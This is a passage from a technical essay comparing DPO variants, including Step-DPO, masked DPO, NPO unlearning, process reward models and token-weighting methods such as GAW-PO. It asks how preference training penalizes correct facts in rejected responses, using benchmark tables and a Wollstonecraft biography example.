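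The exemption reversed likelihood displacement. Under plain DPO, correct solutions became less likely, while under the exempting version they became more likely. This is good evidence that the penalty on correct steps in rejected solutions was causing the decline. But accuracy hardly moved:

| Test | Starting model | Plain DPO | Correct steps exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepSeek | 68.39% | 68.54% |
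| GSM8K | Qwen | 67.17% | 66.11% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek | 46.94% | 46.96% |
| MATH | Qwen | 47.78% | 48.38% |

The lost probability may have been mostly harmless, or the model may have stopped solving some problems and started solving equally many others. Wang and colleagues also suggest that penalizing a correct step can sometimes be useful, because the step may belong to an approach that fails. In their experiments, a moderate threshold for counting steps as correct gave better accuracy on MATH than a very strict or very lenient one. This argument is weaker for factual text, where a correct statement such as Wollstonecraft's birth year is worth including even if the next sentence is wrong.

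### Contrasting only the first wrong step

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) avoid penalizing early correct steps by making them part of the prompt. They collect solutions with wrong final answers, and a person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in each. The model then continues several times from the correct steps before the error. The chosen response is the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer, and the rejected response is the original wrong step.

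In one Step-DPO example, the model must find the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. It correctly reduced this to finding a positive number equivalent to −2505 modulo 12, but at step 4 it wrote −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 instead of 15. Plain DPO would penalize the three correct steps before this error, while Step-DPO penalizes only step 4.

With 5,000 training pairs, Step-DPO did better than plain DPO on MATH:

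| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test has 5,000 problems, so the advantage is about 40 problems for the smaller model and 80 for the larger one. The source of the chosen step also matters, so sparing correct steps may not explain the whole advantage. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the smaller model scored only 55.1%, almost the same as with plain DPO. Step-DPO also discards everything after the first error. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, criticize it for ignoring those steps and for relying on people or GPT-4 to find the error.

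Step-DPO carries over to biographies only in part. The steps after an error in a solution often depend on it, so discarding them loses little. But in a biography, the sentence after a false one may contain an unrelated error, which Step-DPO would not correct.

### When the marks are wrong

Masking depends on a marker, the person or model that labels the parts of a response. Suppose a rejected response has 5 false and 15 true sentences, and the marker catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. On average, training then penalizes 4 of the false sentences and 1.5 of the true ones, whereas plain DPO penalizes all 20.

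The same marker looks worse when responses contain fewer errors:

| False sentences out of 20 | False ones penalized | True ones penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

When fewer than about 11% of sentences are false, most of the sentences this marker flags are true. Masking still penalizes far fewer true sentences than plain DPO does, but the more accurate the model, the more precise the marker must be.

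These averages assume that the marker makes mistakes at random. If it flags a true claim in only one response out of ten, the claim's appearances in chosen responses can easily outweigh the penalty. But if it flags the claim every time, Mask-DPO would remove the claim from chosen responses and penalize it in rejected ones, so training would only make the claim less likely. Plain DPO would at least make it more likely whenever it appeared in a chosen response. Obscure facts are the most likely to be affected, since ANAH-v2 counts a claim it can't verify as faulty. The weighting method of Dutulescu and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs no marker.

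### Shorter answers

Preference training can also reduce the number of correct statements by making answers shorter. On the 177 test questions, the average answer had 5.3 sentences before training, 3.7 after plain DPO and 4.0 with masking.

The effect was larger on 183 requests for biographies, a task that the training data did not include. FActScore counted the facts in the average biography:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Score |
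|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| DPO with masking | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |

With masking, errors fell by about half, but correct facts also fell by 28%. The average biography lost 21 claims, nearly 5 of them true. The model dropped false claims at a higher rate than true ones, so shortening alone doesn't explain these numbers. If it had cut both in proportion, 9.5 correct facts and 17.9 errors would have remained.

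Tian and colleagues' method applies DPO to whole responses, yet it kept more correct facts than masking did. The comparison shows that exempting correct sentences is not enough to keep a model stating as many correct facts as before. It doesn't show that masking itself caused the loss, because the two methods used different factuality scores to build their pairs.

The way Gu and colleagues scored answers may explain the shortening. The score is the share of an answer's statements that are true, so a short answer without errors beats a longer one that has more true statements but also some errors, as in the first Wollstonecraft example. Masking sentences in a pair doesn't change which answer won. From many such pairs, a model can learn to say less whenever it is unsure.

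The pairs can also make answers longer. In one variant, the model saw a reference document when writing chosen responses but not when writing rejected ones. After training, it produced 877 correct sentences and 1,347 faulty ones on the 177 test questions, an average of more than 12 sentences per answer. Its score fell below its starting level, to 39.43%, even though it produced nearly twice as many correct sentences.

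Gu and colleagues give an example of an answer that lost supported facts after masked training. Asked about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the model before training wrote that people carve it from greenstone and that Māori women traditionally wore it, both of which the reference document supports. The answer after masked training mentions neither fact and adds that the pendant's exact purpose "is not well-documented".

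### Asking for the fact directly

A model that stops including a fact in long answers may still give it when asked directly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on roughly 2,750 pairs of biographies each, using FActScore to choose the better biography in each pair. The tests included new biographies, open-ended explanations, questions with a false premise, and 946 short questions, such as which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

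| Test | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after DPO | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts per biography | 27.41 | 29.23 | 33.86 | 35.77 |
| Incorrect facts per biography | 6.02 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 3.20 |
| Correct facts per explanation | 18.46 | 19.14 | 26.95 | 29.19 |
| Accuracy on false-premise questions | 22.99% | 36.18% | 82.91% | 56.01% |
| Accuracy on short questions | 68.09% | 65.11% | 74.29% | 70.21% |

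Here, plain DPO made long answers more accurate and gave them more correct facts, so the shortening in Gu and colleagues' biographies is not inevitable. But testing only biographies would have missed a loss on short questions, where accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for one model and 4 for the other. Four other preference-learning methods also lowered this accuracy for both models. Llama-2's accuracy fell further with more training pairs.

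Yuan, Chen and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results outside biographies. One was under-alignment, meaning that training barely changed the model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts. The other was over-alignment, meaning that the model learned something unintended from the pairs, such as writing vaguely. They took text from the trained Llama-2 and checked whether the untrained model would have ranked each token differently. Tokens with a changed ranking were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended explanations, so the researchers concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

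This explains why explanations improved so little, but it is less convincing for the short questions. An unchanged model would have kept its accuracy, but these models got worse. The token test also used only biographies and explanations, and the score for explanations had gone up. In a short answer, one shifted token can make a right answer wrong.

Their remedy, APEFT, adds pairs about single facts. ChatGPT splits the training biographies into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. The model then judges several times whether each fact is true. If its answers differ, the correct answer becomes the chosen response and the wrong one the rejected response. Each of these pairs is a bag with one part, so the label can only refer to that part.

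Adding 2,063 of these pairs raised accuracy on the short questions to 69.56% for Llama-2 and 77.27% for Llama-3, above where both had started. Pairs made from trivia questions about the same famous people did slightly better, at 71.62% and 77.90%, without using facts from the biographies. Practice with short answers may therefore matter more than repairing particular facts. In long answers, the single-fact pairs reduced Llama-3's correct facts per explanation from 29.19 to 25.36.

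The quick recovery suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from the models failing to state facts they still knew. They had sometimes given the right answers before the extra training, and that training mainly taught them which of their own answers to prefer.

### What 256 attempts reveal

Gu and colleagues looked for changes in knowledge by sampling many answers to each question and keeping the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest:

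| Answers sampled | Before training | After masked DPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79% | 70.67% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.38% | 89.80% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.93% | 92.81% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 80.98% | 94.09% | 13.1 |

Training could improve a model by making its good answers more frequent or by changing its internal knowledge. If it only makes good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up when given enough attempts. Earlier work on mathematical reasoning had found that it did. Here a gap of 13 points remained after 256 attempts, and Gu and colleagues concluded that training had changed the model's internal knowledge.

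The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The gap shrank by more than 40%, and the untrained model's best answer out of 16 already scored higher than the trained model's single answer, so much of the improvement could come from making accurate answers more common. The remaining gap might reflect knowledge, or answers too rare to appear in 256 samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in that many samples.

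The score again favors brief, cautious answers, and it measures only what the model gained. One could look for lost facts by collecting every true statement in the untrained model's 256 answers and counting how many never appear in the trained model's answers.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

Research on unlearning provides more direct evidence about whether a penalty deletes knowledge. Its goal is to make a model forget private, dangerous or copyrighted material, and one of its standard methods is half of DPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each text to be forgotten as a rejected response and leave out the chosen one. The loss of negative preference optimization (NPO) is

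$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the text to be forgotten. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ times the weight

$$W = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)\big)$$

This weight equals DPO's multiplier, up to a constant factor, for a pair whose chosen response hasn't changed in probability, so it shrinks in the same way when the text becomes less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the text's probability at full strength.

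NPO's fading weight makes a large practical difference. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the distance the parameters move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. They also tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. One question asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, who is Hina Ameen. The model repeated the meaningless fragment "narr" after gradient ascent, but fluently named someone else, Adeel Ahmed Riaz, after NPO. Both runs also included ordinary training on material the model was supposed to keep.

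The second outcome resembles the earlier calculation in which probability moved from *Frankenstein* to *Dracula*. The penalty stopped the model from giving the correct name but didn't teach it to admit ignorance, so it gave a plausible wrong name.

Some developers now add this kind of penalty to ordinary preference training. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, applies it to the reference model's most likely answer at each step, but only while the trained model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The NPO version raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality adjusted for length, from 41.84% to 43.94%, and a related penalty that averages over tokens raised it to 46.35%. Nobody had labeled the penalized answers as worse, and they could well contain facts to which the model assigns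 high probability. Sun left the effect on factuality for future work.

### Gone or only unsaid?

Facts that seem gone after unlearning often come back when the model answers repeatedly. Most unlearning tests check only the greedy answer, produced by always taking the most likely token. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead samples many answers and scores the most revealing one. If each answer reveals a fact with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers does is $1-(1-p)^k$. A fact that appears in only 2% of answers has a 73% chance of appearing at least once in 64 answers.

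They found that almost all existing unlearning methods, including NPO, leaked more as more answers were sampled. For example, the models were supposed to forget a news article about a Polish bus route whose number had changed from 666 to 669. After NPO, the greedy answer was unrelated text about debris, but one of 64 sampled answers contained "669".

Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain that the model rarely produces the first token of the forgotten answer, but once it does, the remaining tokens follow with high confidence. Since the penalty only weakly affects tokens the model is confident about, the later part of a fact may be almost intact even when its first word is unlikely.

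A correct answer among many samples doesn't always prove that the model retains the fact. A comparison model retrained without the forgotten material also produced "669" in one of its 64 answers, presumably as a guess based on the old number. To show retention, a model has to answer correctly more often than one that never learned the fact.

Repeated sampling doesn't always bring a fact back, either. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method that searches for leaks during training and adds them to the text to be forgotten. On TOFU, it reduced leakage to almost zero even over 128 samples. Penalizing many wordings of a fact suppresses it more thoroughly than penalizing one. In DPO, a true claim that appears in many rejected responses in different words would get this broader penalty.

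Brief retraining is another way to check whether facts are lost. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned it once on the same material. One method lowered its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. After retraining, accuracy returned to about 77%. NPO had lowered accuracy by only a few points in these runs, so they provide little evidence about how well its effects last.

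Retraining on the forgotten text is a weak test of whether the model still has the knowledge, because it could teach the text again. Recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence, because that text doesn't contain the answers. Xu and colleagues found that such training also restored performance, though more slowly. In their experiments, retraining sometimes failed, mostly after many removal requests or high learning rates had damaged the model's general abilities. Permanent loss of only the targeted knowledge was very rare.

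Forgotten knowledge can even return without any training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that if this happens to enough parameters, the model behaves much like the original again and some suppressed knowledge returns.

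Other training methods leave more lasting changes. *KUDA* (2026) removes knowledge by altering the model's internal representations, and the forgetting persisted at 8-bit and 4-bit precision. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that the choice of optimizer affects how well forgetting lasts, even when the loss is the same. On a set of news articles, NPO's effects better survived 4-bit quantization and 100 steps of retraining when the optimizer combined ordinary gradients with rough estimates computed only from loss values.

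These experiments all concern facts that researchers tried to remove. DPO penalizes true statements only incidentally, and training on its chosen responses often makes the same facts more likely again, so facts lost under DPO are probably no more permanently lost than those removed by NPO under similar training. But a user reads only one answer, and a fact that takes 64 attempts or a round of retraining to recover is still missing from it.

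## Can the faulty part be found without marking it?

Masking needs a person or a model to label every sentence or step, and those labels can be wrong. Two lines of research try to avoid this labeling. One trains a judge to find the faulty step, using only labels for whole responses. The other keeps ordinary preference pairs and calculates a weight for each token of the rejected response, so DPO penalizes some tokens less than others.

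### Learning to find the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Developers usually train one on step labels from people, which are expensive, or on estimates of how often a model reaches the right answer from each step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues train one using only the correctness of final answers. After each step $t$, their model outputs $p_t$, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A pooling function combines these probabilities into one for the whole solution, and training moves that probability toward 1 if the final answer is wrong and toward 0 if it is right.

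Max pooling, which takes the highest $p_t$, follows the standard assumption most literally, but only the highest-scoring beginning affects the loss. In a wrong solution, the complete text is the easiest beginning to recognize as faulty because it contains every error and the wrong answer. Once its score is the highest, training raises only that score. In a correct solution, training lowers whichever score is highest, which discourages false alarms at early steps. The model can therefore reach a low loss by scoring every early step near zero and giving a high score only to the complete text of a wrong solution.

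Across 1,024 wrong solutions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The model's ability to find first errors improved early in training and then collapsed.

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which higher scores get larger weights:

$$\hat p = w_1p_1 + \dots + w_Tp_T, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha) + \dots + \exp(p_T/\alpha)}$$

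The temperature $\alpha$ sets how unequal the weights are. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula becomes max pooling, and as $\alpha$ grows, it becomes a plain average.

One of their test problems asks for the smallest possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The third step of the solution goes wrong by using the number 2 twice. The trained judge gave the first three steps scores of 0.18, 0.03 and 0.84. Leaving out the fourth step, which only adds up the numbers, the scores combine as follows:

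| Pooling | Weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 | Combined probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.35 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.26, 0.23, 0.51 | 0.48 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 0.84 |

When a solution is labeled "wrong", training raises each step's "faulty" score in proportion to the step's weight. At $\alpha = 1$, it raises the score of a sound first step like this one about half as strongly as that of the step with the error. Training on correct solutions with similar first steps then has to lower that score again. At $\alpha = 0.2$, nearly all of the increase goes to the third step.

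The pushes follow the weights this closely because the researchers treat the weights as constants when calculating gradients. Otherwise, a step with a high score would gain even more and a step with a low score could be pushed the wrong way, so an early mistake about where the error lies could reinforce itself. With everything else equal, treating the weights as constants raised the judge's score for finding errors from 62.5 to 64.3.

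The example also shows how final answers can mislead. The flawed solution still reaches the right answer, 14, because the valid set 3, 4 and 7 has the same sum. If this solution were in the training data, its label would imply that every step was sound.

### A condition on sound steps

Jia and colleagues prove that their pooling can recover the true step labels if sound instances don't occur too one-sidedly in faulty solutions. They require a fixed number $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of sound instances that occurs at all,

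$$\frac{\Pr[\text{faulty bag with an instance from } S]}{\Pr[\text{fault-free bag with an instance from } S]} \le M$$

This is close to the gamma condition written as odds. If at most a share $1-\gamma$ of a sound part's appearances are in rejected responses, the odds are at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which corresponds to $M$. The conditions differ slightly because one is based on a random part picked from a response and the other on every response that contains the part.

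For solutions, the condition means that the model writing them must finish correctly from each correct beginning at least $1/(1+M)$ of the time. A correct beginning becomes part of a fault-free solution when the model finishes it without an error, so if a problem is so hard that the model never solves it, the labels can't show that any of its first steps were correct.

Given this condition, unlimited data, and a low enough temperature, only the true labels minimize the loss, except on instances that almost never occur. The proof uses temperatures below 0.5, and this upper limit is lower for longer solutions. But the main experiments used a temperature of $\alpha = 1$.

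Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong only at the last step, and the judge correctly gives the first nine steps a score of zero and the last a score of one. At a temperature of $\alpha = 0.2$, the combined probability of an error is 0.94. At $\alpha = 1$, it is only 0.23, so training keeps raising the scores of the nine sound steps. Jia and colleagues describe the temperature as a compromise, because a very low one concentrates the training signal on a single beginning and leaves other faulty beginnings with too little.

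### How well the judge finds errors

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error.

The new judge averaged 40.2 over four groups of problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 38.1 for the next-best method trained without human step labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 37.6 against 30.9. These are clear improvements, but the judge still misses most errors. With the Qwen model, it found the first error in 51% of flawed solutions to school problems, but in only 11% of those to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The next-best method did better than the judge on the two hardest groups.

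In another experiment, the researchers gave the judge more reliable labels. They took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if any, and kept only whether each solution contained one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels scored 64.3 with $\alpha = 0.2$, close to the score of the same model trained on the step labels. Whole-response labels can therefore be almost as useful as step labels when they are this reliable.

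Right answers with flawed reasoning probably explain little of the difference between 40.2 and 64.3. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", the score fell only to 62.0. The two experiments also differed in base model, temperature and training data.

The method also carried over to reasoning in 14 subjects, including law, health and physics, where it scored 46.0 against 49.5 for a judge trained on step labels. It found the first error in 76% of flawed solutions but also reported an error in 67% of fault-free ones, compared with 64% for the trained judge. False alarms on this scale would be a serious problem in a mask, because each one exposes a sound step to the penalty.

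Jia and colleagues did not test their judge as a mask for preference training. They used it to find errors and to pick the best of up to 64 solutions to a problem, where it chose a correct one 55.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the next-best judge. They acknowledge that it performs worse than judges trained on human labels for each step, and that using such judges in reinforcement learning is still an open problem because the trained model can learn to exploit them.

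Treating each beginning of a response as an instance also suits proofs better than biographies. After "She died in Paris", every longer beginning of a Wollstonecraft biography counts as faulty, even the one that ends with the true sentence about *Frankenstein*. A judge of biographies would have to treat each claim as its own instance.

This matters for claim C, the true claim about her life in Paris that appears only in biographies with the false claim B. Suppose the judge scores claim A at 0 and claim B at 1, with $\alpha = 0.2$. The combined probability that a rejected biography is faulty is then 0.987 if the judge scores C at 0 and 0.997 if it scores C at 1. The higher probability gives a lower loss, so training pushes the judge to score C as faulty. With max pooling, C's score would make no difference, since B alone already brings the maximum to 1.

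This doesn't contradict the proof, because C never appears in an accepted biography and so violates the condition on $M$. A judge built on a language model might have learned in pretraining that C is true, but this loss would work against that knowledge.

### Weights without a marker

The second approach changes DPO itself by multiplying each token's log-ratio by a weight. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

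One source is overlap between the two responses. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), address the problem that the same content often appears in both responses, so DPO raises and lowers its probability at once. They measure how similar the content is and reweight what the responses share. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, which represent tokens without their context, so it has the same weakness as matching words.

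A second source is the contrast between two models. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use one model that leans toward good responses, $\pi^+$, and another that leans toward bad ones, $\pi^-$. A token's weight is

$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu c_t}$$

where $k$ and $\mu$ are constants and $c_t$ is the token's log probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log probability under $\pi^-$. The method cuts $c_t$ off at a lower and an upper limit. For rejected responses, $\mu$ is negative, so tokens that $\pi^+$ favors get a smaller penalty. With $k = 1$, $\mu = -1$ and limits of −0.5 and 1.5, a token twice as likely under $\pi^+$ gets a weight of 0.5, and one half as likely gets 1.65.

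The two models can be the same model with different prompts, or one model fine-tuned on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses. The version that worked best trains both models with DPO on the same pairs, but swaps the labels for one of them.

SePO also uses a model trained with DPO, but it selects tokens instead of weighting them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, first train an "oracle" model on part of the preference data, then score every token by how much that training changed its log probability. The main model trains only on the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one, about 30% of each. This is a kind of automatic mask, and the oracle can be much smaller than the main model.

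The fixed share matches errors only crudely, because the number of wrong tokens varies between responses. In a 40-token biography, SePO would penalize 12 tokens even if "Paris" were the only wrong one or the biography had no errors.

TI-DPO weights tokens by their influence and position. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how sensitive the model's top next-token score at the end of a response is to each earlier token. They combine this measure with a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the response, because language models tend to neglect the middle of a text. The curve falls to about 14% of its peak at either end. The influence measure has no sign, so it does not distinguish tokens that matter because they are right from those that matter because they are wrong.

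TBPO, the method from *TokenRatio*, treats the chosen response's token at each position as better than the rejected response's token, given the text before each. It corrects for any difference in quality between the two earlier texts, but the correction depends only on those texts, so it doesn't indicate which of the two tokens is correct. The loss stops at the end of the shorter response, so it doesn't penalize any extra text in a longer rejected response, whether that text is right or wrong.

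On six general benchmarks with Llama 3 8B, the better version of TBPO averaged 70.5, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 66.8 for TIS-DPO. With Mistral 7B, the averages were 61.0 for TBPO, 59.3 for DPO and 59.7 for TIS-DPO. These results don't show whether TBPO spares the correct parts of rejected responses, because a higher average could have other causes.

### Comparing gradients

Dutulescu and colleagues base the weights on a more direct question: would penalizing this token work against what the chosen responses teach? Their method, GAW-PO, answers it before training starts:

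1. **Find the direction of each chosen response.** This is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log probabilities, with each gradient divided by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without the division, the few tokens that surprise the model would dominate the sum.
2. **Average these directions over the whole dataset.** The result represents what chosen responses have in common.
3. **Score each rejected token.** The score $s_t$ is the inner product of the token's gradient with the direction of its own chosen response or with the average direction, whichever is larger.
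4. **Turn the scores into weights.** A high score leads to a small weight.
5. **Train with DPO.** The weights on rejected tokens stay fixed, and every chosen token keeps a weight of 1.

The formula for the fourth step is

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where the maximum is over the tokens of the same rejected response. Suppose the birth year in a rejected biography scores 8, an unrelated word scores 0 and "Paris" scores −4. Dividing by 8 gives 1, 0 and −0.5, so the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62.

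Weights could in principle lie between 0 and 1, but this formula keeps them between about 0.27 and 0.73, so even the best-protected token gets more than a quarter of the usual penalty. Because the scores are relative to the largest one in the same response, a rejected response without any errors still gets weights in this range.

Gradients can expose an error when the chosen response has the right answer in the same place. For the rival tokens "Paris" and "London" after the same text, the inner product of their gradients with respect to the logits is

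$$\sum_j p_j^2 - p_{\text{Paris}} - p_{\text{London}}$$

If each has probability 0.5, this is −0.5, and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the chosen biography says "London", the conflict tends to give "Paris" a larger weight. In practice, the other tokens of the chosen response also affect the score.

Calculating a separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every token would take far too much compute. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore add about 160 million parameters, which they never train, and measure gradients only on those. For each direction, one pass through a response gives the inner product of that direction with every token's gradient, without storing any of the gradients.

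In their examples, the largest weights tend to fall where the rejected response first goes wrong. One rejected answer invents a drug combination out of a gene and a laboratory technique. The tokens that introduce it get high weights, while those that complete the names get low ones. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. But these are three selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often low weights fall on correct tokens.

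### A small gain at ordinary settings

Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with other methods on 11 benchmarks, starting from the same Olmo 3 model each time. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO had the highest average. The table also shows two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training | Average of 11 benchmarks | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
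| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.86 | 66.75 | 31.47 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 66.91 | 33.26 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 67.09 | 30.88 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 67.63 | 31.55 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 67.70 | 34.08 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 67.92 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO leads DPO by just under one point, and most of that lead comes from two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for coding. The learning rate may explain part of the lead, since GAW-PO trained at $10^{-5}$, five times the rate for the DPO model in the table. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed about equally well at large values of $\beta$.

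On GPQA, GAW-PO scored lower than both DPO and the model before preference training. The gap with the starting model is about as large as the variation between that model's runs, but the gap with DPO is larger. Sparing tokens that resemble chosen responses evidently does not guarantee better answers to hard factual questions.

Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. It only has to be done once per dataset and starting model, so it makes more sense for a laboratory planning many runs than for one planning a single run.

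### How much depends on choosing the right tokens?

GAW-PO has a much larger advantage over standard DPO when $\beta$ is small and training can move the model far from its starting point. At $\beta = 0.002$, where DPO lost almost all of its benchmark performance, GAW-PO averaged 47.82, its best result and higher than DPO's at any setting in the sweep.

Two things could explain this. GAW-PO protects particular tokens, but it also reduces the total penalty by about half. To separate these effects, Dutulescu and colleagues trained one model with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the average of GAW-PO's weights. Another got random weights between 0 and 1:

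| Weights at $\beta = 0.002$ | Average | HumanEval+ (coding) | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 67.86 | 34.82 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 68.03 | 34.75 |
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 69.98 | 35.04 |

The uniform weight accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over the supervised model, even though it uses no information about which tokens are correct. It probably helps by giving the model an incentive to keep chosen responses probable. If the log-ratios of both responses fall by 10, DPO's margin stays the same. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the margin falls by about 5 and the loss rises, which discourages likelihood displacement.

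Choosing the tokens by their gradients added another 2.1 points. More than half of that came from HumanEval+, perhaps because correct and incorrect programs share a lot of code. This gain depended on details of the method. In one variant, the researchers sorted chosen responses into groups and compared each rejected token with every group's average direction instead of a single overall average. With two groups, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights, but it returned to about 75.6 with four or eight.

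The evidence on knowledge is mixed. Gradient-based weights beat uniform ones by about two points on MMLU. On GPQA, GAW-PO had scored poorly at the usual $\beta$. Its score rose to 35.04, but uniform and random weights did almost as well. The experiment supports the idea that some rejected tokens are worth protecting, but it doesn't show that true statements are among them.

### What would it take to spare claim C?

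Claim C is a hard case for all of these methods because the preference labels don't distinguish it from claim B. A method that learns only from those labels will give both claims the same penalty unless it separates them by accident or through what a model already knows.

| Method | Likely effect on claim C |
|---|---|
| AAO | Little protection, since no chosen response contains it |
| TIS-DPO | A higher weight than for claims that also appear in chosen responses |
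| SePO | A penalty if its tokens are among the lowest-scoring 30% |
| TI-DPO | A penalty that depends on its position and influence |
| TBPO | No penalty if it comes after the point where the chosen response ends, otherwise a penalty |
| GAW-PO | At least 27% of the usual penalty, and about half if its gradients are unrelated to those of chosen responses |

TIS-DPO could make matters worse for C. DPO training makes C less likely in $\pi^+$, and training on swapped labels makes it more likely in $\pi^-$. The ratio of the two probabilities then suggests that C is a bad claim, so TIS-DPO gives it more weight. The same ratio would work well for B, which is false. SePO's oracle has a similar problem because it learns from the same labels.

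The prompt-based version of TIS-DPO might do better. If one prompt asked for an accurate biography and the other for an inaccurate one, the contrast between them could draw on the model's own knowledge of Wollstonecraft. But this would work best for well-known facts, which need the least protection.

GAW-PO offers C partial protection. If a chosen biography says that she died in London, the gradients can show that "Paris" conflicts with it, but they show no comparable conflict for C. The weight on B could then rise above 0.5 while the weight on C stays near 0.5. C would still get a large part of the penalty, and even a reduced penalty can add up with a small $\beta$ or long training.

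More reliable protection needs information from outside the labels. *TLCR* (2024) gets it from GPT-4, which is given both responses and revises the rejected one with as few edits as possible. *TLCR* treats the tokens GPT-4 deletes or replaces as bad and those it keeps as neutral. A smaller model learns to predict these categories, and its confidence $D$ that a token is good becomes a reward of $2D - 1$ for reinforcement learning. A token with $D = 0.1$ gets −0.8, and a neutral one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.

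If GPT-4 changed "Paris" to "London" and kept the sentence about the French Revolution, C would count as neutral. For that to happen, GPT-4 must know the fact and not delete C just because the chosen response omits it. The smaller model, trained from Llama-2-7B, must also recognize new true claims without GPT-4's help. Its training data concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, so it might not learn to recognize facts at all.

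Jiang and colleagues use a similar edit more directly, by making the corrected text the chosen response. C then appears in both responses, so most of its penalty cancels. The tokens that differ get a higher weight of $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ caps $1/p$. If $\delta$ is at least 10, a wrong token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 11, while one with probability 0.9 gets about 2.1. Llama-3-70B made edits about as useful as GPT-4's, so the editor doesn't have to be the strongest model.

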